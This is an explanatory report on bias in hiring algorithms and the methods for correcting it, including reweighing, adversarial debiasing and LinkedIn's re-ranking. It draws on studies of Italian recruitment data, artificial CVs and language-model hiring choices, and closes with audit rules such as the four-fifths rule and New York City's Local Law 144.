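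*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO improved the average accuracy across groups on most of its datasets, but took longer to train than ordinary methods. On one artificial dataset, the model had misclassified nearly all of the minority cases. Group DRO corrected about half of these errors but lost some accuracy on the majority. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports a less favourable result on a task that involved labelling text with codes and sub-codes. A standard robust method reduced the average group loss, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes.

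*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is the most relevant recent test for an employer because it used tables of personal records. Kim, Jo and Chae adapted TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled training records. In a simulation where two minority groups made up 10% of the training data, TabPFN typically placed only 23% of its attention for a minority case on records from that case's own group. It predicted correctly for about 31% of the worst-served group.

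The adaptation changes how TabPFN distributes this attention, leaves almost all of the model fixed, and doesn't need group labels. One version finds clusters of similar records with the same outcome and applies group DRO to the clusters. The other makes predictions from several subsets of the training data and prepares the model for different mixtures of them. In the simulation, the clustering version raised minority cases' attention to their own group to 56%.

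The table shows accuracy in the worst group on real data. The last four rows concern predictions of high income.

| Test | TabPFN | Adapted using clusters | Adapted using subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks | 47.9% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Trained and tested in the same state (average of three) | 66.8% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Trained in Arizona, tested in Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
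| Trained in Massachusetts, tested in Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Trained in Michigan, tested in Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

The adaptation helped in most tests, but both versions did worse than plain TabPFN when moved from Massachusetts to Michigan. Kim and colleagues define a group by both an attribute and an outcome, such as women with high incomes. Ordinary models often miss such people because high incomes are rare among them, so part of the gain probably comes from correcting for a rare outcome. The results are weaker evidence of how the method would serve people who are scarce in the data for other reasons.

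### Breaking the link between group and outcome

Hiring studies often use *reweighing*, which sounds like importance weighting but does something else. It aims to make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. Each record gets the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose a firm has ratings for 800 men and 200 women. It recorded 60% of the men and 30% of the women as good performers.

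| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, good | 480 | 0.90 | 432 |
| Men, poor | 320 | 1.15 | 368 |
| Women, good | 60 | 1.80 | 108 |
| Women, poor | 140 | 0.66 | 92 |

After reweighing, 54% of both men and women have good ratings, but women still count as 200 people out of 1,000. If half of future applicants are women, women are still as underrepresented as before. The formula raises the weight of underrepresented combinations of group and outcome, and it lowers the weight given to women with poor ratings. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) instead describes the method as giving more importance to underrepresented groups.

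*Balanced sampling* also breaks the link, and it changes the group shares too. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that discards records until each outcome has equal numbers from each group. The firm would keep the records of all 200 women, 60 of the men with good ratings and 140 of the men with poor ones, and discard the other 600. Fabris and colleagues think it can reduce the effect of job segregation, in which the records for a job come mostly from one sex.

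*Label massaging* changes the recorded outcomes. A preliminary model scores everyone. The developer then relabels the highest-scoring women with poor ratings as good and the lowest-scoring men with good ratings as poor. In this example, 48 changes in each direction would bring both groups to 54%.

All three methods suit a firm whose managers underrated women, if men and women performed equally well. If the ratings were accurate, massaging introduces errors and the other two methods teach the model the wrong success rates. Even if the managers were biased, the methods don't identify the women who were misjudged. Reweighing leaves every one of them labelled as poor, and massaging chooses whom to relabel using a model trained on the same biased ratings. Only a fresh, blind assessment of the women's work would show who was misjudged.

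### Hiding the group from the model

Another family of methods tries to remove information about a protected attribute, so that the model can't use proxies for it.

*Correlation removal* subtracts from each numerical feature the part that a straight-line regression can predict from the protected attribute. Suppose men average 10 years of experience, women average 7, and the overall average is 9.4. The method shifts both groups to an average of 9.4, so a woman with 8 years gets 10.4 and a man with 8 years gets 7.4. No single feature then correlates with sex, but several features together may still reveal it.

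CVs need different tools. Fabris and colleagues review rules that delete first names, titles and gendered words such as "waitress", and judge that they often have little effect because so much else in a CV indicates gender. A stronger method is to train a classifier to predict gender, then delete the words it relies on most. In one study of CV screening, this made gender considerably harder to predict, with little loss of performance.

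The *prejudice remover* acts during training. It adds a penalty to the loss:

loss + η × (mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute)

Mutual information measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group. With equal numbers of men and women, it is zero if the model accepts half of each, and 0.19 bits if it accepts 75% of the men and 25% of the women. A larger η reduces the differences between groups but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of such methods, notes that the version in a popular software library works only with logistic regression and attributes with two values.

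*Adversarial debiasing* trains two models against each other. The main model predicts an outcome such as job performance, and the adversary predicts the applicant's sex from the main model's output or internal representation. Training rewards the main model for accurate predictions and for the adversary's errors. Fabris and colleagues cite studies in which this narrowed some gaps in job recommendations and brought groups' scores closer together on synthetic CVs.

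One variant doesn't require recorded protected attributes. It discourages the model from encoding the applicant's name in its representation of a CV, since names carry information about gender and ethnicity. In the study that Fabris and colleagues describe, this narrowed the gaps in true positive rates between genders but not between ethnic groups.

Methods that remove proxies reduce large differences in selection rates, but the improvements are unconvincing when the original differences are small. Reducing a difference in the developer's test data also doesn't guarantee the same reduction when the model is used.

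Hiding group membership from a model can harm an underrepresented group. If the same diploma means different things in the north and south, a model trained with every trace of region removed has to give northern and southern holders the same score, and with few southern records that score will suit northerners. Hiding group membership makes most sense when the recorded differences between groups are false.

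### Separate cut-offs for each group

Post-processing changes how the firm uses the model's scores without changing the trained model. The simplest method sets a different cut-off for each group. If a model accepts 80% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, lowering the women's cut-off until it accepts 80% of qualified women closes the equal opportunity gap. Equalised odds is harder because lowering a cut-off raises the true positive rate and the false positive rate together. Matching both rates across groups may require making some decisions at random.

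Setting the cut-offs requires outcomes from each group. If the firm has outcomes for only 20 qualified women and the model accepted 15 of them, the margin of error on its 75% estimate is about 19 percentage points, so the firm can't tell whether there is a gap to close. Asiaee and Aryan's correction for demographic parity doesn't need new outcomes, and Shifty withholds a model when the data can't support a fairness guarantee, but neither improves the scores.

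Some platforms use a finer version of the same idea, which replaces each score with a percentile. A woman's new score is the fraction of qualified women whose old scores were no higher than hers, and a man's new score is the corresponding fraction of qualified men. Any cut-off on the new scores then accepts the same fraction of qualified people from both groups, at least in the data used to calculate the percentiles.

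Post-processing methods generally need each applicant's group when a decision is made, whereas most methods that act before or during training need it only for the training records. Fabris and colleagues suggest that hiring systems use post-processing less often because of this requirement and legal doubts about changing outcomes by group.

### Re-ranking at LinkedIn

Recruiters often look at a ranked list and stop after the first page or two, so the order matters more than any cut-off. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn re-ranks the candidates it shows to recruiters.

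The system first finds the members who match a recruiter's search and uses the proportions of men and women among them as the target. The existing model then scores the candidates, and a re-ranking algorithm builds the list from the top down. At each position, it checks whether either group would fall below its target share of the list so far, rounded down to a whole number of people. If so, it adds that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't yet reached its target, rounded up.

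Suppose the target is 60% men and 40% women. The best four men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, and the best two women score 0.85 and 0.80. Ordinary ranking puts four men and one woman in the top five. The re-ranked list starts with two men. By the third position it must contain at least one woman (40% of 3 is 1.2), so the woman with 0.85 comes next. The man with 0.90 is fourth and the woman with 0.80 is fifth, in place of the man with 0.88.

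Geyik and colleagues prove that this algorithm always meets the minimum shares when there are two or three groups. With four or more, it can fail because several groups may each need a candidate at the same position to meet their minimums. Their other algorithm always succeeds by moving earlier candidates when necessary. In simulations with random scores, the first algorithm kept the list closer to the original order of scores than the alternatives did, and LinkedIn adopted it.

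*Skew* measures a group's representation as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of the top results to its target share. A skew of zero means the two shares are equal. If men are 20% of the top 100 and the target is 40%, their skew is ln(0.5), or −0.69.

LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom, chosen at random, received re-ranked lists.

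| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum shares at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-represented gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A skew of −0.259 means the worse-represented gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means it had about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all recruiters using the product.

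This is strong evidence that re-ranking can change who appears on a list without making recruiters less active, but it doesn't show who got hired or how well they did. Zhao and Wei point out in their review of AI in recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), that behavioural data of this kind mix up exposure, preference and qualification. None of the 40 works they coded evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

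Geyik and colleagues re-ranked candidates at the last step for practical reasons. Re-ranking works with any scoring model, so LinkedIn can replace the model without redesigning the correction. The site also applies other rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, and these could upset the balance achieved by an earlier correction.

But re-ranking doesn't make the scores more accurate. Suppose 100 southerners match a search and 40 of them could do the job, but the model learned so little about southerners that its scores for them are no better than random. If re-ranking guarantees southerners 20 places on the list, on average only eight of those 20 will be able to do the job, whereas an accurate model could have found 20 who can. The recruiter may then wrongly conclude that southern candidates are weak.

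The target itself can also underrepresent a group. To set it, LinkedIn counts a person as qualified if their profile matches the search. If southerners describe the same skills in words that the search doesn't cover, few will match, and the target share for southerners will be low from the start.

A firm can also intervene earlier, by changing its job adverts. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, trained a language model to rewrite adverts. A simulated matching engine finds the candidates closest to each new advert, and the language model gets a higher reward when their mix of genders and locations is closer to a chosen target. Because the engine is simulated, a better score doesn't show that more people from the missing groups would apply. If they did apply and the firm hired some of them, the firm would also gain the records it lacks.

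### Matching the method to the cause

The causes in this table often occur together, so a developer may need methods from more than one row.

| Cause | Methods that can help | Methods that can't correct the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records | Targeted collection; synthetic records from an outside source that covers the group; importance weighting or group DRO, if the data include enough of the group to learn from | Duplicated records, or synthetic ones made from the same data, which add no facts; reweighing, which keeps the group shares; group cut-offs and re-ranking, which keep the same scores |
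| Prevalence shift | Scores and cut-offs corrected for the new prevalence; weights based on both group and outcome | Weights based on group shares alone; more records with the old prevalence |
| Relationship shift | Outcome records from the new place; new features that explain the difference; a separate local model | More records from the old place, however weighted; removing information about the place; re-ranking |
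| Label bias | New ratings from better assessors; reweighing, massaging or hiding the group, if the recorded difference between groups is false | More ratings from the same assessors; importance weighting by group share; group DRO or equal opportunity cut-offs that rely on the biased ratings |

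## Studies of recruitment data and hiring models

Employers rarely publish recruitment records, because CVs contain sensitive personal information. AEQUITAS, an EU-funded project on bias in AI, obtained data from two companies that recruit in Italy. Akkodis, an engineering company, supplied records of its candidates. Adecco, a staffing company, supplied one day of recommendations from the software that matches people to its vacancies. Many other researchers use artificial CVs.

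### The Akkodis records

The Akkodis records cover 2019 to 2023 and contain 21,377 rows. Staff added a row at each step of a candidate's application, such as a request for a CV or a technical interview. AEQUITAS's *Akkodis Dataset Analysis* keeps only the last row for each candidate, which leaves 12,263 people, 76.8% of them men.

Akkodis imported 53.5% of the 12,263 profiles from outside sources, such as university databases, and these profiles have no CV yet. The analysts conclude that there is no way to assess whether these people were suitable. Only about 11% of entries include a year of recruitment, and 28% include an overall interview score.

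A model trained on the records could learn which candidates Akkodis's recruiters tended to advance or hire, given details such as their degree and experience. The records don't show how people performed after Akkodis hired them, so the model couldn't learn who would do the job well. The recorded reasons for rejection include a closed vacancy, salary and lost availability as well as poor technical skills, and some people marked as hired also have a rejection in their feedback. A model that treated every rejection as evidence of low ability would therefore learn from wrong labels.

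Keeping one row per candidate can make the problem worse, because it discards any interview scores in the earlier rows. Anyone training a model on these data would do better to combine each candidate's rows.

The records contain too few people from legally protected categories for a model to learn much about them. The labels for these categories, Article 1 and Article 18, match Italy's 1999 law on the employment of disabled people, which also covers some other groups, such as the orphans of people killed at work. Only 0.4% of candidates, about 49 people, have either label. If Akkodis hired one in ten of them, a model would have about five hires to learn from. The true share could be higher, because the analysts counted every blank entry as "No".

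The shares of men and women can also change as candidates move through the hiring process. Fabris and colleagues warn that biased early decisions cause later samples to misrepresent some groups. If recruiters interviewed 30% of the men in the Akkodis records and 20% of the women, women would fall from 23% of candidates to 17% of interviewees. A model trained on interview scores would then learn from a less balanced sample than the original candidate list.

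Whether 23% is too few women depends on the group used for comparison. Borghesi (2024) explains in the dataset's public record, *AEQUITAS. WP7. T7.3. Hiring Data For STEM Field. v1.0*, that the data cover only candidates and jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Women's representation ratio would be much lower when measured against all Italian workers than against people qualified in those fields.

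The balance between regions is harder to judge because AEQUITAS presents the regional breakdown in charts, without a table of counts. Its list of residences includes all 20 Italian regions and more than 60 countries, but one candidate is enough to put a region on the list. The project also removed citizenship to protect candidates' privacy, so researchers can't use the data to check whether recruiters treated foreign nationals differently. Country of residence is a poor substitute because many foreign nationals live in Italy.

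The analysts' code appears to count people living in Poland as living outside Europe. It compares each person's country of residence with a list of European countries that includes "POLAND", but the records use "REPUBLIC OF POLAND".

### Adecco's matching tool

Adecco's tool extracts information from CVs, compares it with the requirements of a vacancy and ranks the people in Adecco's database. Recruiters then interview some of them and propose a shortlist to the client. The snapshot contains the ten highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, according to *Dataset and use-case context*, a short guide to the data.

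*Fair Candidate Screening System*, a notebook from a student project at the University of Bologna, analyses this snapshot of 8,647 matches between 6,798 candidates and 865 vacancies. The data doesn't show who got a job, so the notebook counts a candidate as "hired" if the tool gave the match a score of at least 99.8. The table shows the 8,520 matches left after removing incomplete records and rare job sectors.

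| Group | Matches | Scored 99.8 or more | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern men | 4,350 | 2,645 | 61% |
| Northern women | 3,335 | 2,100 | 63% |
| Central men | 296 | 141 | 48% |
| Central women | 424 | 272 | 64% |
| Southern men | 82 | 43 | 52% |
| Southern women | 33 | 2 | 6% |

The south, including the islands, accounts for 115 matches, or 1.3% of the total, although about a third of Italy's population lives there. Only four of the 115 involve people from Campania, Puglia or Calabria, and none involve people from Sicily. This doesn't prove that the tool overlooks southerners, because every match pairs a person with a job less than 100 kilometres away. Southerners could appear in large numbers only if Adecco had many vacancies near them that day.

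The 6% rate for southern women is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each vacancy can have up to ten candidates, so the 33 matches could come from as few as four vacancies. If none of the nearby candidates suited those vacancies well, they would all score low, whatever their sex. The records also lack education data for 73% of matches, which makes it difficult to compare southern women with equally qualified people elsewhere.

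The snapshot leaves out everyone the tool ranked eleventh or lower. If the tool wrongly gave low scores to many southern women, most of them would be missing from the data, and the few who remained might appear to have received fair scores. Data from a single day also can't show whether a gap persists or reflects that day's vacancies.

The snapshot also does not include the data developers used to build the tool. AEQUITAS names unrepresentative training data as a possible source of bias, but nobody can confirm this from a list of recommendations. Testing it would require the original training data, or at least a way to retrain the tool on a different sample.

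### The distance penalty

One source of regional disadvantage is the tool's scoring rules, which lower the scores of candidates who live far from the employer. AEQUITAS found this by mapping each step of the recruitment process, using interviews with people involved in it.

The distance penalty is a written rule, so it would still apply if the training data included enough southern CVs to be representative. If the rule deducts 0.1 points per kilometre, a candidate 60 kilometres away loses 6 points and an equally qualified candidate 10 kilometres away loses 1.

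The penalty mainly affects people in remote or thinly populated areas, who tend to live further from employers. A southerner who applies for a job nearby receives only a small penalty. AEQUITAS recommends removing the penalty or applying it only when a vacancy demonstrably requires someone local.

If a tool has a written rule that penalizes distance, a new model trained on its scores will associate distance, and perhaps region, with low scores. The rule can then look like learned bias, because nobody wrote it into the new model. AEQUITAS reports that features related to distance did carry this disadvantage into the outputs of its experimental models. To isolate the rule's effect in the original tool, a tester could score CVs that differ only in address, then repeat the test with the penalty switched off to see whether any gap remains that the rule doesn't explain.

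### Corrections tested on the Adecco data

AEQUITAS tested three methods meant to stop a model from using protected attributes or their proxies: correlation removal, the prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing. It reports that adversarial debiasing best balanced fairness and performance, clearly improving the fairness measures while keeping accuracy stable. The project's description of the case gives no figures for these results.

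The study then created artificial datasets with extreme imbalances between groups. Adversarial debiasing still produced fairer results than the other methods, but it became less effective when minority groups were very small. The study's description doesn't give the size at which this happened, so an employer can't use it to set a minimum group size.

One possible reason for the decline is that the adversary, the second model that tries to identify people's groups, can be accurate without recognising a very small group. If southern women are 0.4% of the records, an adversary that labels every record as not a southern woman is still correct 99.6% of the time. Training therefore does little to make the main model remove the information that distinguishes these women.

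A correction could also make a model almost useless without much effect on its accuracy. In the student notebook, ordinary logistic regression correctly predicted about 62% of the "hired" labels, but predicting that everyone was hired would have been right 61% of the time.

Adversarial debiasing gave a similar result in the notebook's test sample of 2,556 matches. With the weakest fairness penalty, the gaps between groups fell below 0.1 percentage points, but their exact sizes imply that the model accepted every candidate except one northern man. With the strongest penalty, it accepted everyone, which satisfies demographic parity but doesn't help a recruiter choose.

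Small groups also made the notebook's fairness measures unstable. One measure, the *equalised odds ratio*, is the smaller of two ratios: the lowest true positive rate across groups divided by the highest, and the same for false positive rates. A value of 1 means that equalised odds holds. The notebook divided the data into five parts and tested a model on each. The data included only two "hired" southern women, so at least three of the five test sets had none. The ratio was zero in four sets.

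The average ratio across the notebook's five tests was 0.15. Adding six copies of the records of "hired" southern women raised the average to 0.60 for the same type of model without any fairness correction, and accuracy hardly changed. Much of the apparent unfairness had come from how the measure handled missing cases.

AEQUITAS also examined how software that compares the wording of CVs and job adverts can favour one sex. Replacing gendered words with neutral ones narrowed the gaps in ranking but didn't close them, especially in subgroups with few people. The project warns that groups defined by both gender and nationality were too small for reliable tests.

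### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

The best-known hiring model to fail is an experimental tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and later abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men. It gave lower scores to CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club.

A shortage of women in the data would not necessarily cause this penalty, although people often cite the case as an example of missing data. Suppose a company received CVs from 900 men and 100 women and hired 20% of each group. A model trained to predict who was hired would have no basis for penalising the word "women's", because people with that word on their CVs were hired as often as everyone else. If the company had hired only 10% of the women, the same model could learn to penalise the word. The cause would then be past hiring decisions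 or a real difference between the applicants.

If the developers trained the tool to look for CVs resembling those of past employees, a shortage of women among those employees could be enough to lower the scores of CVs containing the word "women's". Such a tool may give low scores to anything unusual, and "women's" would be unusual if most past employees were men, even if the company had treated every applicant fairly. The public accounts don't describe the training labels in enough detail to show whether the shortage of women or unfair treatment of applicants was responsible, and both could have contributed.

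### A gap despite correct labels

A model can also disadvantage women when the data include plenty of women and the labels are correct. Loos (2026) showed this in *Fairness in public screening models for hiring tasks*, using 1,730 artificial CVs from FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in hiring.

For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) invited workers and jobseekers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland to donate anonymous CVs and answer questions about themselves from June 2023 to May 2024. They received 1,211 usable CVs from 1,139 submissions, then generated artificial CVs with similar statistical properties. The artificial CVs contain education, work experience and skills but no names or photographs.

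Women made about half of the donations, and people with a disability made 7%. Saldivar and colleagues consider the donors representative of the European workforce in gender, age and whether they felt foreign where they lived. But 78% of the submissions were in Spanish, and people in computing, engineering, clerical work and business administration were over-represented. The researchers think recruiting donors online made it harder to reach manual workers. The artificial CVs are likely to share these imbalances.

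The donated CVs also lacked an employer's judgement of each person. Loos therefore used a fixed scoring rule, which ignored sex and other sensitive attributes, to decide who counted as qualified. This let Loos test whether models would create a gap even without biased managers. Loos trained three models: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; BERT, a language model; and JobBERT, a version of BERT adapted to job-related text.

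All three models disadvantaged women, with true positive rates 27.3 to 45.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. With gaps of that size, a model that accepted 80% of qualified men would accept only 35% to 53% of qualified women. Loos attributes the gaps to men and women working in different sectors.

In a simplified example, there are 100 men and 100 women. Eighty of the men are engineers and 20 are care workers, and the numbers are reversed for the women. Under the rule, 60% of engineers and 20% of care workers are qualified, regardless of sex. A crude model accepts all the engineers and rejects all the care workers.

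| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified engineers (accepted) | 48 | 12 |
| Qualified care workers (rejected) | 4 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 92% | 43% |

The model misses most of the qualified women because it relies on their sector, even though it is not given anyone's sex and all the labels are correct. More records with the same pattern would not help unless the model learned to distinguish qualified care workers from unqualified ones.

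The same example shows why reweighing, which gives more weight to qualified women and less to qualified men, might fail. After reweighing, 54% of engineers and 26% of care workers count as qualified, so the crude model still accepts all the engineers and rejects all the care workers. Loos found that reweighing had no useful effect on XGBoost, helped BERT modestly and made JobBERT less fair.

Label massaging worked best, cutting XGBoost's equal opportunity gap by up to 77%. But the original outcomes in this experiment were correct by definition, so the method narrowed the gap by training the model on labels that wrongly marked some unqualified women as qualified and some qualified men as unqualified. Adjusting the cut-offs after training gave competitive results with a smaller loss of performance, which makes it more attractive when an employer trusts its labels and can lawfully use each applicant's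 sex.

Loos also changed the demographic composition of the data. The fairness measures changed, while the models' predictive performance stayed stable. A change in group shares alone shouldn't alter a fixed model's equal opportunity gap. In the thesis's abstract, Loos doesn't explain why the fairness measures changed.

One possibility is that changing the demographic mix also changed the mix of sectors within each group. Suppose half of the women in the example above were engineers. The crude model would then accept 30 of 40 qualified women (75%), and the gap would shrink from 49 points to 17. Overall accuracy would fall only from 70% to 67%.

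Another possible explanation is chance. If a test set contained 346 CVs, a fifth of the total, and 60 of them were from qualified women, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points for women's true positive rate and about 5 for overall accuracy. Fairness measures could therefore vary more between tests than accuracy does, just because they depend on fewer people. Repeating each test on many random samples of the same size and composition would show how much of the variation was due to chance.

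Artificial CVs are useful for experiments like this because the researcher knows which labels are correct. They can't show how large the gap would be with a real employer's applicants, or whether the people a model chose would do the job well.

### When candidates' preferences change

A hiring system's outcomes can also change because applicants want different things. In *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) simulated this with preferences for full-time and part-time work. They interviewed human resources staff at three Italian companies and used the answers to specify how details such as experience and skills affect one another in artificial job adverts and CVs.

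Each simulation had 300 vacancies and 1,000 candidates. Half the candidates were men, and half were women or non-binary people. About 87% of the vacancies were full-time. At the start, 76% of men wanted full-time work, compared with 41% of the other candidates. A fixed formula gave candidates points for suitable education, experience and skills, and up to one more point if their preferred hours matched the vacancy.

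A man's preferred hours matched those of a randomly chosen vacancy about 69% of the time (0.76 × 0.87 + 0.24 × 0.13), compared with 43% for the other candidates. If a match under the hours rule added one point, men scored 0.26 points more on average, even when the groups were otherwise equal.

Iommi and colleagues then varied the preferences of one group at a time. When almost all of the women and non-binary candidates wanted part-time work, their chance of a match fell to about 14% and the ranking favoured men more strongly. The gap disappeared when both groups had similar preferences, and it reversed when 95% of men wanted part-time work. Giving no points for hours also removed the gap, whatever the candidates preferred.

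The experiment illustrates how a change in the mix of features within a group can produce these gaps. If an employer moved into a region with less childcare, for example, fewer women might be able to work full-time, and a scoring formula that had produced similar results for men and women elsewhere would then favour men. Under-representation can't explain the gaps in the experiment, because each group always made up half of the candidates and the formula didn't learn from data.

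Whether the employer should change the formula depends on the job. Some roles may need full-time staff, but a firm that merely prefers full-time applicants could drop the rule. The simulation doesn't show how often either situation occurs, or how real recruiters weigh working hours against skills.

### Disability in a language model's training data

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to compare candidates without training their own hiring model. The relevant sample is then the text that developers used to train the language model, including the examples used in *post-training* or *alignment*, the later stage that teaches it how to respond to people.

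In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models on 177 US occupations. They created eight versions of each artificial CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The researchers compared these choices statistically to separate the effect of each attribute from the effect of education, experience and skills.

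Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. Human employers showed a much larger disability penalty in the past field experiments that the researchers used for comparison, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

Wang and colleagues compared ten models with versions that had not been post-trained. Post-training increased the disability penalty by 152%, but it also made the models much more responsive to everything on a CV, raising the weight they gave each qualification by 235% to 352%. The disability penalty therefore shrank relative to the value of qualifications. A penalty that had cancelled out a year of education before post-training would cancel out only about seven to nine months afterwards. By contrast,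 the advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weight on qualifications.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only family of models in their study with fully open data. They examined 110,295 examples intended to teach the model safe behaviour. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The difference was larger among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that advocated a group's equal standing, the shortfalls were 34% and 40%.

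They also measured how changing a candidate's description altered the model's internal activity. By the model's final layer, post-training had shifted the effect of describing a candidate as female or Black towards selection, and the effect of describing a candidate as disabled slightly away from it. This matches the models' choices, but it doesn't show that the scarcity of disability content caused those choices.

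There are several reasons to be cautious about that explanation. The comparison of training data covers only three attributes in one family of models. Disability content was scarcer than content about race or gender, but it still made up 4.6% of the examples, or about 5,000. Wang and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned different norms for disability, since fair treatment can require an employer to make adjustments, not just treat everyone identically. The penalty was also larger in occupations with more disabled workers, which would be unexpected if the models were simply unfamiliar with disabled people in those jobs.

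A shortage of training examples about the treatment of disabled people is different from a shortage of their personnel records. An example that argues for equal treatment can teach a model how to respond to a disclosed disability, but it contains no evidence about how a disabled person performed at work. To test whether the missing examples matter, researchers could add more of them, repeat the post-training from the same starting model and give both versions the same hiring choices. They would also need a version trained with the same number of extra examples on an unrelated subject, to rule out the effect of longer training.

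## Audits of hiring tools and what the law requires

An employer can check a hiring tool for bias by comparing how often it selects applicants from different groups. New York City requires this kind of audit for some tools. The European Union's AI Act regulates the data that developers use to train and test these tools. Small groups cause problems under both laws because auditors and developers need enough records from a group to learn anything about it.

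### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The model in the earlier table of applicants accepted 36% of women and 50% of men, so the impact ratio for women was 0.72. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the same two rates.

In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines that included the *four-fifths rule*, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves only a few people. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

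Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 4 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.8, which just meets the rule. If the tool selects one fewer woman, the ratio falls to 0.6.

With so few women, chance can easily decide the result. A tool that selects men and women with the same 50% probability will still select three or fewer of the ten women, and fail, about 17% of the time. If it selects women with a probability of only 30%, it will select four or more, and pass, about 35% of the time. With 100 women, each of these errors would happen about 2% of the time. These figures treat the men's rate as exactly 50%.

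The average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris and colleagues. A group that makes up 4% of applicants might have only about four applicants per vacancy, so an auditor usually has to combine many vacancies.

Like the demographic parity gap, the impact ratio does not account for who was qualified. A tool could have a ratio of 1 even if its choices among southerners were no better than random. To detect this, the auditor would need to know who was qualified, including among the people the tool rejected.

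### Paired applications and checks on the process

Auditors who have too few real applicants can write artificial applications. Researchers have long tested human employers with pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's apparent race. Fabris and colleagues cite studies in which employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. A tester can submit thousands of such pairs to a hiring tool.

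However, a paired test detects only the tool's response to the detail that changes. If southerners describe their experience in words that the tool doesn't recognise, putting a southern address on a northern CV won't reveal the problem.

Audits that examine how a tool handles each step of an application can also find problems that more representative training data would not fix. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) describes a 2020 audit of HireVue, whose software scores recorded video interviews. Some answers were too short for the software to score, and HireVue then found that minority candidates were disproportionately likely to give short answers, such as "I don't know". Sheard attributes this to poor design, because the software neither warned candidates about short answers nor prompted them to say more.

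Regulators' audits can also reveal such faults. But Zhao and Wei note that these audits may leave out the vendor's name and details of the model, so an employer may not be able to tell whether a reported fault affects the tool it uses.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

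The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or region. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The employer might still face a discrimination claim.

The city's rules require auditors to use *historical data*, meaning records of real applicants whom employers assessed with the tool. These records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use other data, called *test data*. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained it.

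Pooling records from several employers makes the results more precise but can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women. At each of the first nine, the tool selects 50 men and 50 women. At the tenth, it selects 50 men and 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.94 in the pooled data but 0.4 at the tenth employer. An employer that has never used the tool could rely on a pooled audit even if its own applicants are very different from those in the data.

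An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can still work out the ratio.

A percentage is a poor test of whether there is enough data. In an audit of 20,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 390, even though that is large enough for a fairly precise estimate, but in an audit of 200 would have to include a group of four. Southern women made up 0.4% of the Adecco matches, so an auditor could have left them out under a similar rule for region and sex.

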